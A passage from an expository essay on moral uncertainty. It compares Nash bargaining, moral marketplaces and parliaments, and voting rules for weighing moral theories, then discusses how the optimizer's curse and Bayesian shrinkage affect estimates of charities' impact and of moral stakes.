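The split matches the credences because the exponents match them, so the match is not independent evidence that the agent should divide the money this way. The rule also ignores real differences in stakes. If both hypotheses measured value in lives saved, and a unit of money saved 1,000 times as many lives under the second, the second cause would still get 10.

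### What happens without an agreement

Bargainers measure their gains from the *disagreement point*, the outcome if they fail to agree. When a union negotiates with an employer, that outcome might be a strike. Moral theories do not literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. One is the *anti-utopia point*, which gives each theory the worst value it assigns to any available option. Another is the random dictator, which Armstrong used to set scales. A third is an outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

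In the budget example, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the values of disagreement under the first and second hypotheses. This leaves *S* = 100 − *d*₁ − *d*₂ to bargain over. The Nash rule gives the first cause *d*₁ + 0.9*S* and the second *d*₂ + 0.1*S*, as long as neither amount is negative.

| Outcome without an agreement | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | First cause gets | Second cause gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause gets anything (also the anti-utopia point) | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
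| Random dictator | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| The agent splits the money equally out of habit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The second cause gets half and the rest goes unspent | 0 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| A disaster for the first hypothesis only | −900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, the hypothesis with 10% credence gets everything. Failure to agree would be so bad under the first hypothesis that it gains a lot from an agreement even if its cause gets nothing. With only 1% credence, the second hypothesis would get everything if *d*₁ were −9,900 or lower. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition of this kind and conclude that the Nash rule resists fanaticism better than the weighted sum but is not immune to it. They are unsure whether realistic cases meet the condition, because that depends on the disagreement point, which nobody knows how to choose.

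A bad option can also change the disagreement point. In one of their examples, Abdullah must choose between grant applications and is divided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
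| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal. Without the rat research application, the anti-utopia point is 10 and 0, and disease eradication has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the application lowers the anti-utopia point to −50 and 0. The product is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, so Abdullah switches to cash transfers even though he would never fund the rat research.

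Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by measuring the anti-utopia point only over the *Pareto frontier*, the options for which any alternative that is better for one theory is worse for another. They note that a variance rule could also measure spread only over the frontier. That would exclude the doomsday action that disrupted the simulated trolley agents, so bargaining has no special advantage here.

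### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

The Nash rule gives the same result if the agent divides its credence in a theory between two identical copies, because *x*⁰·⁴ × *x*⁰·⁵ is *x*⁰·⁹. This is a clear advantage over following the most probable theory. The Nash rule also explains why many donors want to divide their money between causes even when each cause has constant returns, whereas maximizing the weighted sum would require giving everything to one.

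The explanation works less well when the options include lotteries. Maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of each theory's expected gain. A lottery with a 90% chance of giving the whole budget to the first cause and a 10% chance of giving it all to the second has an expected value of 90 under one hypothesis and 10 under the other. The rule therefore ranks this lottery equal to dividing the money 90 to 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that donors who want to divide their money would be just as happy with the lottery. One could reply that if many donors randomized, their total giving would be divided about 90 to 10 anyway. They answer that this would use a theory of moral uncertainty to help solve a coordination problem, and that it is better to work out the theory in the abstract before considering its practical consequences.

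Their other main objection is that the rule's advice depends on whether the agent makes two decisions separately or together. Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. The table gives the value of each combination under each theory, with total utilitarianism first.

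| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers each decision by itself, the two theories disagree and she has equal credence in them, so under the Nash rule she tosses a coin both times. The two tosses together have an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she considers the decisions together, she lets two people die and funds the work on extinction. This has a value of 9 on both theories, because each decision follows the theory on which more is at stake.

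The Nash rule can therefore respond to stakes, but only by comparing decisions within a theory, and only if the agent considers those decisions together. A weighted sum with fixed scales gives the same answer whether the agent considers them together or separately, provided the theories treat the two issues as independent. Largely for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a weighted sum of normalized functions in 2019. They thought fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree.

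### Giving each theory a share

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a version that begins with shares of the agent's resources. They point out that large philanthropic donors already divide their money roughly by credence, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supports the practice. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar donor, who might give 60% of her earnings to global health charities. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, earlier proposed giving each theory's imagined representative a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory.

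In their *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each representative owns its share and can spend it alone or make contracts with the others. The disagreement point is the result if each spends its share as it likes. In the budget example, the first representative spends 90 on the first cause and the second spends 10 on the second cause. Neither can gain from a contract, so this is also the final division.

Contracts matter when the representatives would otherwise cancel each other out. Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or mosquito nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to each, the values are

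- Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

Without a contract, half the money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, which both theories value at zero. The product of the gains is 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets, an outcome both theories value at 3. Multiplying either function by ten multiplies the product by ten and leaves the agreement unchanged.

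If Jane instead had 90% credence in total utilitarianism, the representatives would begin with 90% for fertility treatment and 10% for contraception. The same calculation gives about 78% for fertility treatment, 22% for nets and nothing for contraception. This division is better than the original one according to both theories, so the approach can avoid waste without giving the theories equal influence.

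A choice between whole actions is harder to divide than a budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each view's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the agent's credence in that view. Suppose ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. The agent can block one shaft and save all the animals in it, or block neither and save six giraffes and twelve canaries. The agent has equal credence in a view that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. On the first view, the lottery saves the equivalent of 15 giraffes on average, while blocking neither shaft saves 18. On the second, the figures are 7.5 and 9, so both representatives agree to block neither.

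Sometimes no such agreement is possible. If an agent has 10% credence that it should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% credence that it should not, the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. The three disagree about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to let the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real and then take the most probable action. That spares the man, but the less probable theory then has no influence unless its representatives can make a deal.

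Kaczmarek and colleagues also answer the objection about Jenny by saying that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider both decisions together, so she should choose the compromise. This gives a reason for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead the agent can plan. Someone who could decide on only one issue at a time would still have to toss two coins.

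### A parliament of theories

An older proposal, which *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) credits to Nick Bostrom and others, is an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The theories' delegates debate, bargain and vote. Under simple majority rule, the first hypothesis in the budget example would have 90 of 100 seats, so its delegates would have no reason to offer the other ten anything.

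Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in 2021. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, they propose a parliament with *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ten delegates out of a hundred then have a 10% chance of deciding, which gives them something to trade. Newberry and Ord object to leaving the agent's choice to chance, so the delegates can bargain as if the vote were a lottery, while the agent takes the option most likely to win.

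This may not produce a 90–10 split of the budget, because when values are linear, the delegates have no reason to prefer the split to the lottery. If they don't agree to the split, the agent gives everything to the first cause. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that Newberry and Ord do not say which formal model of bargaining the delegates should use.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, found a strange consequence of letting delegates trade. Suppose it once seemed equally likely that the universe could support at least 3↑↑↑3 computations or only about 10¹²⁰. Tom wants as much valuable computation as possible, and Eve cares mainly about her own life in the near future. Both could gain from a bet in which Tom pays Eve a million dollars if the universe is small and Eve pays Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom accepts the unequal terms because, by his standards, money can do vastly more good in a large universe.

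Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same kind of deal. Those who cared about using cosmic resources would give up influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. But our universe now appears to be limited to about 10¹²⁰ computations. Delegates with little interest in cosmic resources would therefore govern an agent that honored the deal, even though 10¹²⁰ computations could support an enormous number of lives.

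The effect can be total in the budget example. Let the agent have 100 to spend in whichever universe turns out to be real, and suppose each unit spent on the first cause does *K* times as much good in a large universe as in a small one. Before the agent learns which universe it is in, the Nash product is proportional to

(*s* + *Kl*)⁰·⁹ × (200 − *s* − *l*)⁰·¹

where *s* and *l* are the amounts the first cause gets in the small and large universes. If *K* is above 9, the product is largest when *l* is 100 and *s* is 0. An agent in the small universe then gives nothing to the cause favored by a hypothesis in which it has 90% credence. Starting from the marketplace's proportional shares leads to the same deal once *K* is above about 17.

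The agent could respond by honoring only the deals that delegates would have made knowing what it knows now. It would then divide its money 90 to 10, since the delegates would have known that the universe was small. But this gives up a trade that both sides wanted in advance. Without the trade, the first cause gets 90 and the second gets 10 in either universe. With it, the first cause gets 100 in the universe where its money does the most good, and the second cause's expected amount rises from 10 to 50.

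The agent must therefore either follow a bargain based on outdated evidence or use a policy that was worse under every hypothesis when it was adopted. The same problem affects Forethought's suggestion that unbounded views might trade away their influence in small universes. A parliament that settled everything at the start would also have to anticipate every way its members' credences might later change.

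### Voting without bargaining

A voting rule can ignore scale without needing a disagreement point. The simplest is *My Favourite Theory*, which follows whichever theory has the most credence, so it gives the whole budget to the first cause on either scale. However, its advice depends on how the agent counts theories. To address this problem, Gustafsson has suggested counting two theories as versions of one if the agent is certain it will never face a choice where they recommend different things.

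MacAskill objects that an agent could be almost certain of some view that gives priority to the worse off but unsure how much priority they should get. If the agent had more credence in utilitarianism than in any single version of that view, the agent would follow utilitarianism even when every version recommended something else. Gustafsson replies that if these versions clearly belong together, there must be a better way to count theories, which the rule could use instead. This reply answers the example, but the agent still has to find that better way of counting.

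The *Borda rule* uses each theory's whole ranking. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change its ranking, so it doesn't change the scores. The rule also works for theories that only rank options.

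The result can depend on which options are available. Suppose the agent must give the whole budget to one cause, so the first scores 0.8 and the second −0.8. Now add nine other ways of supporting the second cause, all of which both hypotheses rank below the original way. The first hypothesis ranks the first cause at the top, and the second hypothesis ranks it last. The first cause now scores 8.0 and the original way of supporting the second scores 8.2, so the agent switches to the second cause because of nine options it would never take. Measuring scores over all possible options would avoid this, but Gustafsson points out that with infinitely many options most scores become infinity minus infinity.

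*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) gives every theory the same total number of votes to distribute among the options in a choice. Unlike the trolley agents' vote budgets, these votes cannot be saved for a more important decision. A theory that assigns values in definite proportions distributes its votes in those proportions. The agent then weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and adds them up.

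This method removes the effect of multiplying a function by a constant but not the effect of adding one. A theory that values two options at 1 and 2 gives them one-third and two-thirds of its votes. If it values them at 101 and 102 instead, the difference falls from 33% of its votes to about 0.5%, although its preferences are the same. Always setting the worst option to zero would solve this, but the method would then equalize the distance between the mean and the minimum. This is the mean-min rule, which treats rare, very good options differently from rare, very bad ones.

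The trimmed mean and weighted median of Szabo and colleagues are voting rules that limit the influence of improbable theories but still use the numerical values. The trimmed mean drops only whole theories. A 10% trim removes theories from each end as long as their combined credence is no more than 10%, and the agent averages the rest.

Their proofs show why the size of the trim matters. Suppose an agent has all its credence in one theory, which ranks A above B, and then adds theories with a combined credence of no more than 10%. The original theory has too much credence to be dropped, so every added theory falls at one end of the list and is removed. An added theory with more than 10% credence cannot be removed this way, so its values can outweigh everything else if they are large enough, as in a weighted sum. The median avoids this because a theory with more than half the credence always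 supplies the middle value.

The table compares the rules when the agent can divide the budget in whole units. Each entry gives the amounts for the first and second causes.

| Rule | Original scale | Second function multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Nash product from the anti-utopia point | 90, 10 | 90, 10 |
| My Favourite Theory | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Borda rule | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
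| Weighted sum after variance normalization | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Weighted median | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

Only the Nash rule divides the money. The trimmed mean and median are not scale-invariant in general, because rescaling a theory can change which values are extreme. They therefore need the shared scale that Szabo and colleagues assume. The only evidence for them is these proofs and the worked example of the firefighting robot, and no one has tested them over many decisions.

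### Choosing what every theory ranks lower

Dropping whole theories can also make the trimmed mean violate unanimity. In the following example, all three theories rank A above B.

| Theory | Credence | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0 | −1 |
| Second | 30% | 100 | 99 |
| Third | 10% | 10,000 | 98 |

For A, the third theory gives the highest value and has only 10% credence, so a 10% trim drops it. The credence-weighted average of the other two is 33.3. For B, the third theory is in the middle, so it stays and the average is 38.9, and the agent chooses B. Removing exactly 10% of the credence from each end, and keeping part of a theory's credence where necessary, would avoid the problem.

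Szabo and Modgil found that adjusting credences to context can have the same effect. In one version of their hospital example, the robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its consequences. The other 40% is in two-level utilitarianism, which applies rules where they exist and calculates consequences otherwise. Both theories rank the left room, which contains the insulin, above the right room, which contains the patient. Act utilitarianism assigns the rooms values of 1 and 0, and two-level utilitarianism assigns them 4 and 3.

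Because the robot cannot predict consequences reliably, Szabo and Modgil multiply its credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever that theory relies on such predictions, then rescale the credences to add up to one. For the left room, both theories rely on predictions, so the credences remain 60% and 40%. For the right room, the second theory can be applied using a simple rule about saving lives, so the robot's credence in it rises to 87%. The weighted sums are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right.

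Szabo and Modgil prove that this violation can occur under a broad class of rules and adjustments, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. In one example of the paradox, women had higher admission rates than men in each department of a university but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few applicants. Szabo and Modgil therefore regard the violation as a natural result of taking context into account.

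The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. An applicant belongs to one department or another, whereas the robot is choosing between two rooms, and the left room is better whichever theory is correct. The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's values leaves its preferences unchanged, but the sums become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. If predictions are unreliable, adjusting the estimated values would be safer than adjusting the credence in each theory.

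Gustafsson shows that rules can also violate unanimity over a series of choices, even when each choice seems reasonable by itself. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. The choice it then faces depends on which theory the argument supports.

| Option | First theory's value if the argument supports it | Second theory's value in that case | First theory's value if the argument supports the second | Second theory's value in that case |
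|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, the theory with 60% credence ranks "up" first and the other ranks "down" first, so My Favourite Theory chooses "up" each time. The Borda rule and both range and variance normalization over the available options also choose "up", because with only two options these three methods ignore how far apart a theory places them.

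If the first theory is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it. Always choosing "up" then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always choosing "down". The calculation is the same if the second theory is correct. The agent therefore follows a plan that is worse in expectation on both theories, and showing this requires no comparison between them. Gustafsson also constructs a longer example in which the stakes do not depend on the argument the agent hears.

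Bargaining over one choice at a time has the same problem. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to choose "up" with 60% probability in each case. The expected value on either theory is then 3.64, still below 4.

A weighted sum with any fixed scale avoids it. Suppose the agent multiplies the second theory's values by *k* in both choices. It chooses "up" in the first case only if *k* is below 0.5 and in the second only if *k* is above 2, so it never chooses "up" in both. Narrow normalization fails because it changes the relative scale of the two theories from one choice to the other.

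The agent could instead apply a rule once to complete plans, before hearing the argument, and then keep to the result. Gustafsson objects that this makes its later choice depend on options it no longer has, and gives special importance to the moment when it made the plan. A broad variance rule based on a fundamental prior also avoids this example, because it keeps the scale fixed. But Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now could depend on its past priors.

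## Estimates of charities' impact: choosing by overestimated stakes

A weighted sum with fixed scales gives consistent advice over a series of choices, but the agent first has to estimate how much is at stake under each hypothesis. Similarly, charity evaluators estimate how many lives different programs save and fund the program with the highest estimate. Even a careful evaluator's highest estimate tends to be too high, so the chosen program usually saves fewer lives than expected.

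Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It can occur even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose an evaluator is as likely to overestimate a program as to underestimate it. A program can rank first because it is good or because the evaluator's errors happened to favor it, and errors have raised the estimates of most programs that rank first.

The effect is easiest to see when all the programs are equally good, so their estimates differ only because of errors. The table shows how far the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average, if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit.

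| Number of programs | Average error in the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* that the curse is excessive optimism, not bad decisions. If every estimate is equally uncertain, the program with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated 30 programs whose true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, then added errors with a standard deviation of 50. The highest estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the program with the highest estimate was in fact the best one in just over half the runs.

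Decisions do suffer when some estimates are more uncertain than others. In another simulation, titotal made half the programs speculative, with the same spread of true effects as the rest but estimation errors four times as large. A speculative program had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programs and funding the one with the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the one with the highest estimate overall.

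### Shrinking an estimate toward the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution for how good programs are, treats each estimate as noisy evidence, and ranks the programs by their average value given that evidence. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the result is a weighted average of the estimate *V* and the prior mean *μ*:

adjusted estimate = *α* · *V* + (1 − *α*) · *μ*

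*α* = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

In titotal's simulations, *α* is 0.8 for the ordinary programs and 0.2 for the speculative ones. An estimate of 200 lives for an ordinary program drops to 160, and a speculative program needs an estimate of 800 to match that. Without the adjustment, the evaluator picked the better of the highest-rated ordinary program and the highest-rated speculative one about 30% of the time. With the adjustment, this rose to 75%.

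Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same formula to argue that an extreme estimate with weak evidence behind it should hardly affect a decision. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he measures the value of an action in units that give the prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then offers a very rough estimate of *X*, so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2*X*. Karnofsky represents this by giving the error a standard deviation of *X* as well. The adjusted estimate is

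*X* / (*X*² + 1)

This is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and about 0.001 when *X* is 1,000. Once *X* exceeds 1, raising it lowers the value, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by offering more. Karnofsky contrasts this with an agent that merely allows a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless. That agent's expected value is still 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as *X* increases.

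An estimate needs less discounting when the evidence for it is better. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considers *K* independent, equally rough estimates that all equal *X*. The adjusted value is *KX* / (*X*² + *K*), which is at most half the square root of *K*. A single rough estimate can therefore justify a value of at most 0.5, while 100 can justify up to 5. Karnofsky concludes that when information is poor, an evaluator should look for new ways to check a promising claim.

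### Errors measured in factors of ten

An agent comparing value hypotheses is like an evaluator with a list of speculative programs. Its errors about stakes are also likely to be factors, such as ten times too high or a hundred times too low. Suppose, as with the multiplier on amplifications, that the base-10 logarithm of a scale follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Then

mean / median = exp((*s* · ln 10)² / 2)

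which is again about 14 when *s* is 1. The mean exceeds the median because an error of a factor of ten upward adds nine times the true value, while the same error downward removes only nine-tenths of it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, makes the same point about tiny probabilities. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 times the middle one.

Errors in estimating stakes do damage when they differ between hypotheses. Inflating every hypothesis's stakes by the same factor of 14 would do no harm, since only the ratios between scales matter. Suppose an agent has 90% credence in a familiar hypothesis and correctly estimates its stakes at 1. It divides the other 10% equally among 100 unfamiliar hypotheses, each favoring a different option. Their true stakes are also 1, but the agent has to estimate them. An unfamiliar hypothesis outweighs the familiar one if the agent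 estimates its stakes at more than 900, since 0.001 × 900 is 0.9.

If the errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the highest of the 100 estimates is typically about 290, and there is a 15% chance that at least one exceeds 900. If the standard deviation is a factor of 100, the highest is typically about 84,000, and at least one almost certainly exceeds 900. When that happens, the hypothesis with the highest estimate determines what the agent does, although it should have only 1/900 of the familiar hypothesis's weight.

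Errors in credences make this worse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, calls such credences "hazy probabilities". Three atheists asked for the probability that a god exists might answer 10%, 1% and 0.001%. If an agent's credence and its estimate of the stakes have independent errors of one factor of ten each, their product is about 200 times too high on average.

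### When the agent has already made the correction

The curse affects an agent that takes its estimates at face value, but an agent that uses them as evidence to update a correct prior has already corrected for it. When such an agent expects stakes of 50, the true stakes are 50 on average, however many alternatives it compared before choosing. If it then lowered its estimate for the chosen option because that option had ranked highest, the new estimate would be too low on average.

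Noah Haber proposed ranking programs by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of each program's estimated cost-effectiveness. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), GiveWell replies that its researchers already adjust doubtful inputs, so Haber's method would penalize uncertain programs twice. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a response to Karnofsky, gives a similar warning about other people's estimates. Someone who has already allowed for the rarity of excellent programs has used part of the prior, and a second adjustment would count that part again.

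The curse is therefore an objection only to using raw estimates in the weighted sum, not to the sum itself. Correct adjustment can even raise an estimate. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal expects to meet two equally common types of mugger, one honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and the other with probability 10⁻²⁰. He cannot tell them apart, so whichever type he guesses he has met, the right probability is the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, and promises enough to make the offer seem worth 1.5 days at the probability Pascal guesses. If he guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth 0.75 days and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is really worth about 7,500 days.

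The same thing happens with scales. Suppose the agent's prior for a hypothesis's stakes has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and its estimate has errors of the same size. Once the agent adjusts its estimate for this prior, the expected stakes are about 3.8 times the square root of the original estimate.

| Estimate of the stakes | Expected stakes after the adjustment |
|---|---|
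| 1 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 119 |
| 1 million | 3,800 |

The adjustment pulls estimates toward 14, the mean of the prior, and sharply reduces the largest ones. But the expected stakes still grow without limit as the estimate grows. Russell reaches the same conclusion about probabilities, because the discount for error is always finite and a large enough promised value outweighs it.

### The dispute over thin tails

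Karnofsky's formula gave the more comforting result that the largest claims are worth almost nothing. This result depends on a normal prior, which has very thin tails. Ten standard deviations from the mean, its density is lower than at the center by a factor of about 10²². *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that such a prior practically rules out extreme returns before anyone looks at the evidence.

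Carl Shulman gave examples in the comments on Karnofsky's second post. Vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. On a normal prior, the chance that a charity is seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions, so an evaluator would have to treat even the record of smallpox vaccination as an error or a hoax. The evaluator could also conclude, without examining any evidence, that humanity will never settle other planets, because settling them would make past work on tracking dangerous asteroids more valuable than the prior allows.

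Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and defended a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the impact is normally distributed. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that even this has too thin a tail to allow for successes like smallpox eradication. Karnofsky thought the exact shape mattered less than whether the prior probability of an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. He had not proved this, but a calculation supports him. The table applies his rough estimates, each with an error as large as the estimate itself, to a normal prior and to two priors over impacts *x* above 1.

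| Prior | Adjusted value of an estimate of 1,000 | Adjusted value of an estimate of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Density proportional to *x*⁻³ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Density proportional to *x*⁻¹·⁵ | 64 | 2,100 |

An extreme claim barely changes the evaluator's estimate under the middle prior, which meets Karnofsky's condition, but larger claims keep gaining influence under the last prior, which does not. The threshold between the two cases is a density of *x*⁻², which also separated finite from infinite expected amplifications. Shrinkage therefore protects an agent from extreme estimates only if the agent's prior already made extreme stakes rare enough.

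Some enormous estimates also have fairly small errors. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* uses the search for large asteroids as an example. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once every 100 million years, and a program costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent one. By this calculation, each $10,000 saved about one life and one ten-billionth of humanity's future. The program was therefore about as cost-effective as aid that saves a life for $1,000 if the whole future is worth about ten times as much as everyone now alive. Astronomers can reduce the uncertainty about asteroids, but not about how much the future is worth.

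### No outcome to compare with

GiveWell can check some of its estimates. It gave $17 million to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, and predicted that the grant would avert about 4,000 deaths. GiveWell (2026) now puts the figure at about 8,000, mainly because the program cost half as much per child as expected. An evaluator with enough such comparisons could estimate the two variances in the formula, which measure how large the evaluator's errors usually are and how much programs really differ.

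Even for charities, such data are scarce. GiveWell cuts one study's estimate of how much childhood deworming raises adult income by 87%, because no other study has replicated the result and the effect seems implausibly large. GiveWell acknowledges that the cut could be too large or too small, since it cannot observe the true effect. Coverage Critic argues that most proposals for a Bayesian correction assume data that nobody has, and that a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution.

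For moral theories, the data do not exist. No outcome of a lie could show how bad the lie was under an absolute ban on lying compared with how bad a death is under utilitarianism. The agent can observe only the spread of its own estimates of stakes, which reflects both real differences and errors. Suppose these estimates have a median of 1 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the agent estimates one hypothesis's stakes at a million.

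| Share of the variance due to real differences | Expected stakes after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| All | 1 million |
| Three-quarters | 230,000 |
| Half | 14,000 |
| One-quarter | 230 |
| None | 1 |

Consulting more people would not settle which row is right, because even if they all gave similar answers, they might share a mistaken intuition.

The agent also needs a value to shrink toward. Karnofsky found this difficult to choose even for charities. The prior for a deworming charity could come from other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and the choice can cause large disagreements. With value hypotheses, the choice of prior can bring back the two-envelopes problem. Suppose the charity director guesses that the human-priority function needs a multiplier of 1,000, and that the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the prior's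 median is the multiplier that makes a human matter equally under both hypotheses, a human is worth about 120 chickens, and the charity should help the 1,000 chickens. If the median is instead the multiplier that makes a chicken matter equally under both hypotheses, a human is worth about 106,000 chickens, and the charity should help the human.

The director could instead shrink estimates toward the scale that variance normalization gives. That would treat equal variance as a first guess about how theories really compare, and normalization is hardest to defend as a description of how they compare. If skeptics about comparison are right, there is no true scale, so the variance of the agent's errors is undefined and the formula cannot be applied.

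Using medians would avoid the inflated means. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) uses them because its fat-tailed distributions produce unrealistically high means. For a log-normal distribution, taking the median amounts to averaging orders of magnitude. But an agent that valued its options this way would be indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, although the gamble saves 505 on average. Ord called this a very bad way to measure impact, and Karnofsky agreed that nobody should endorse it.
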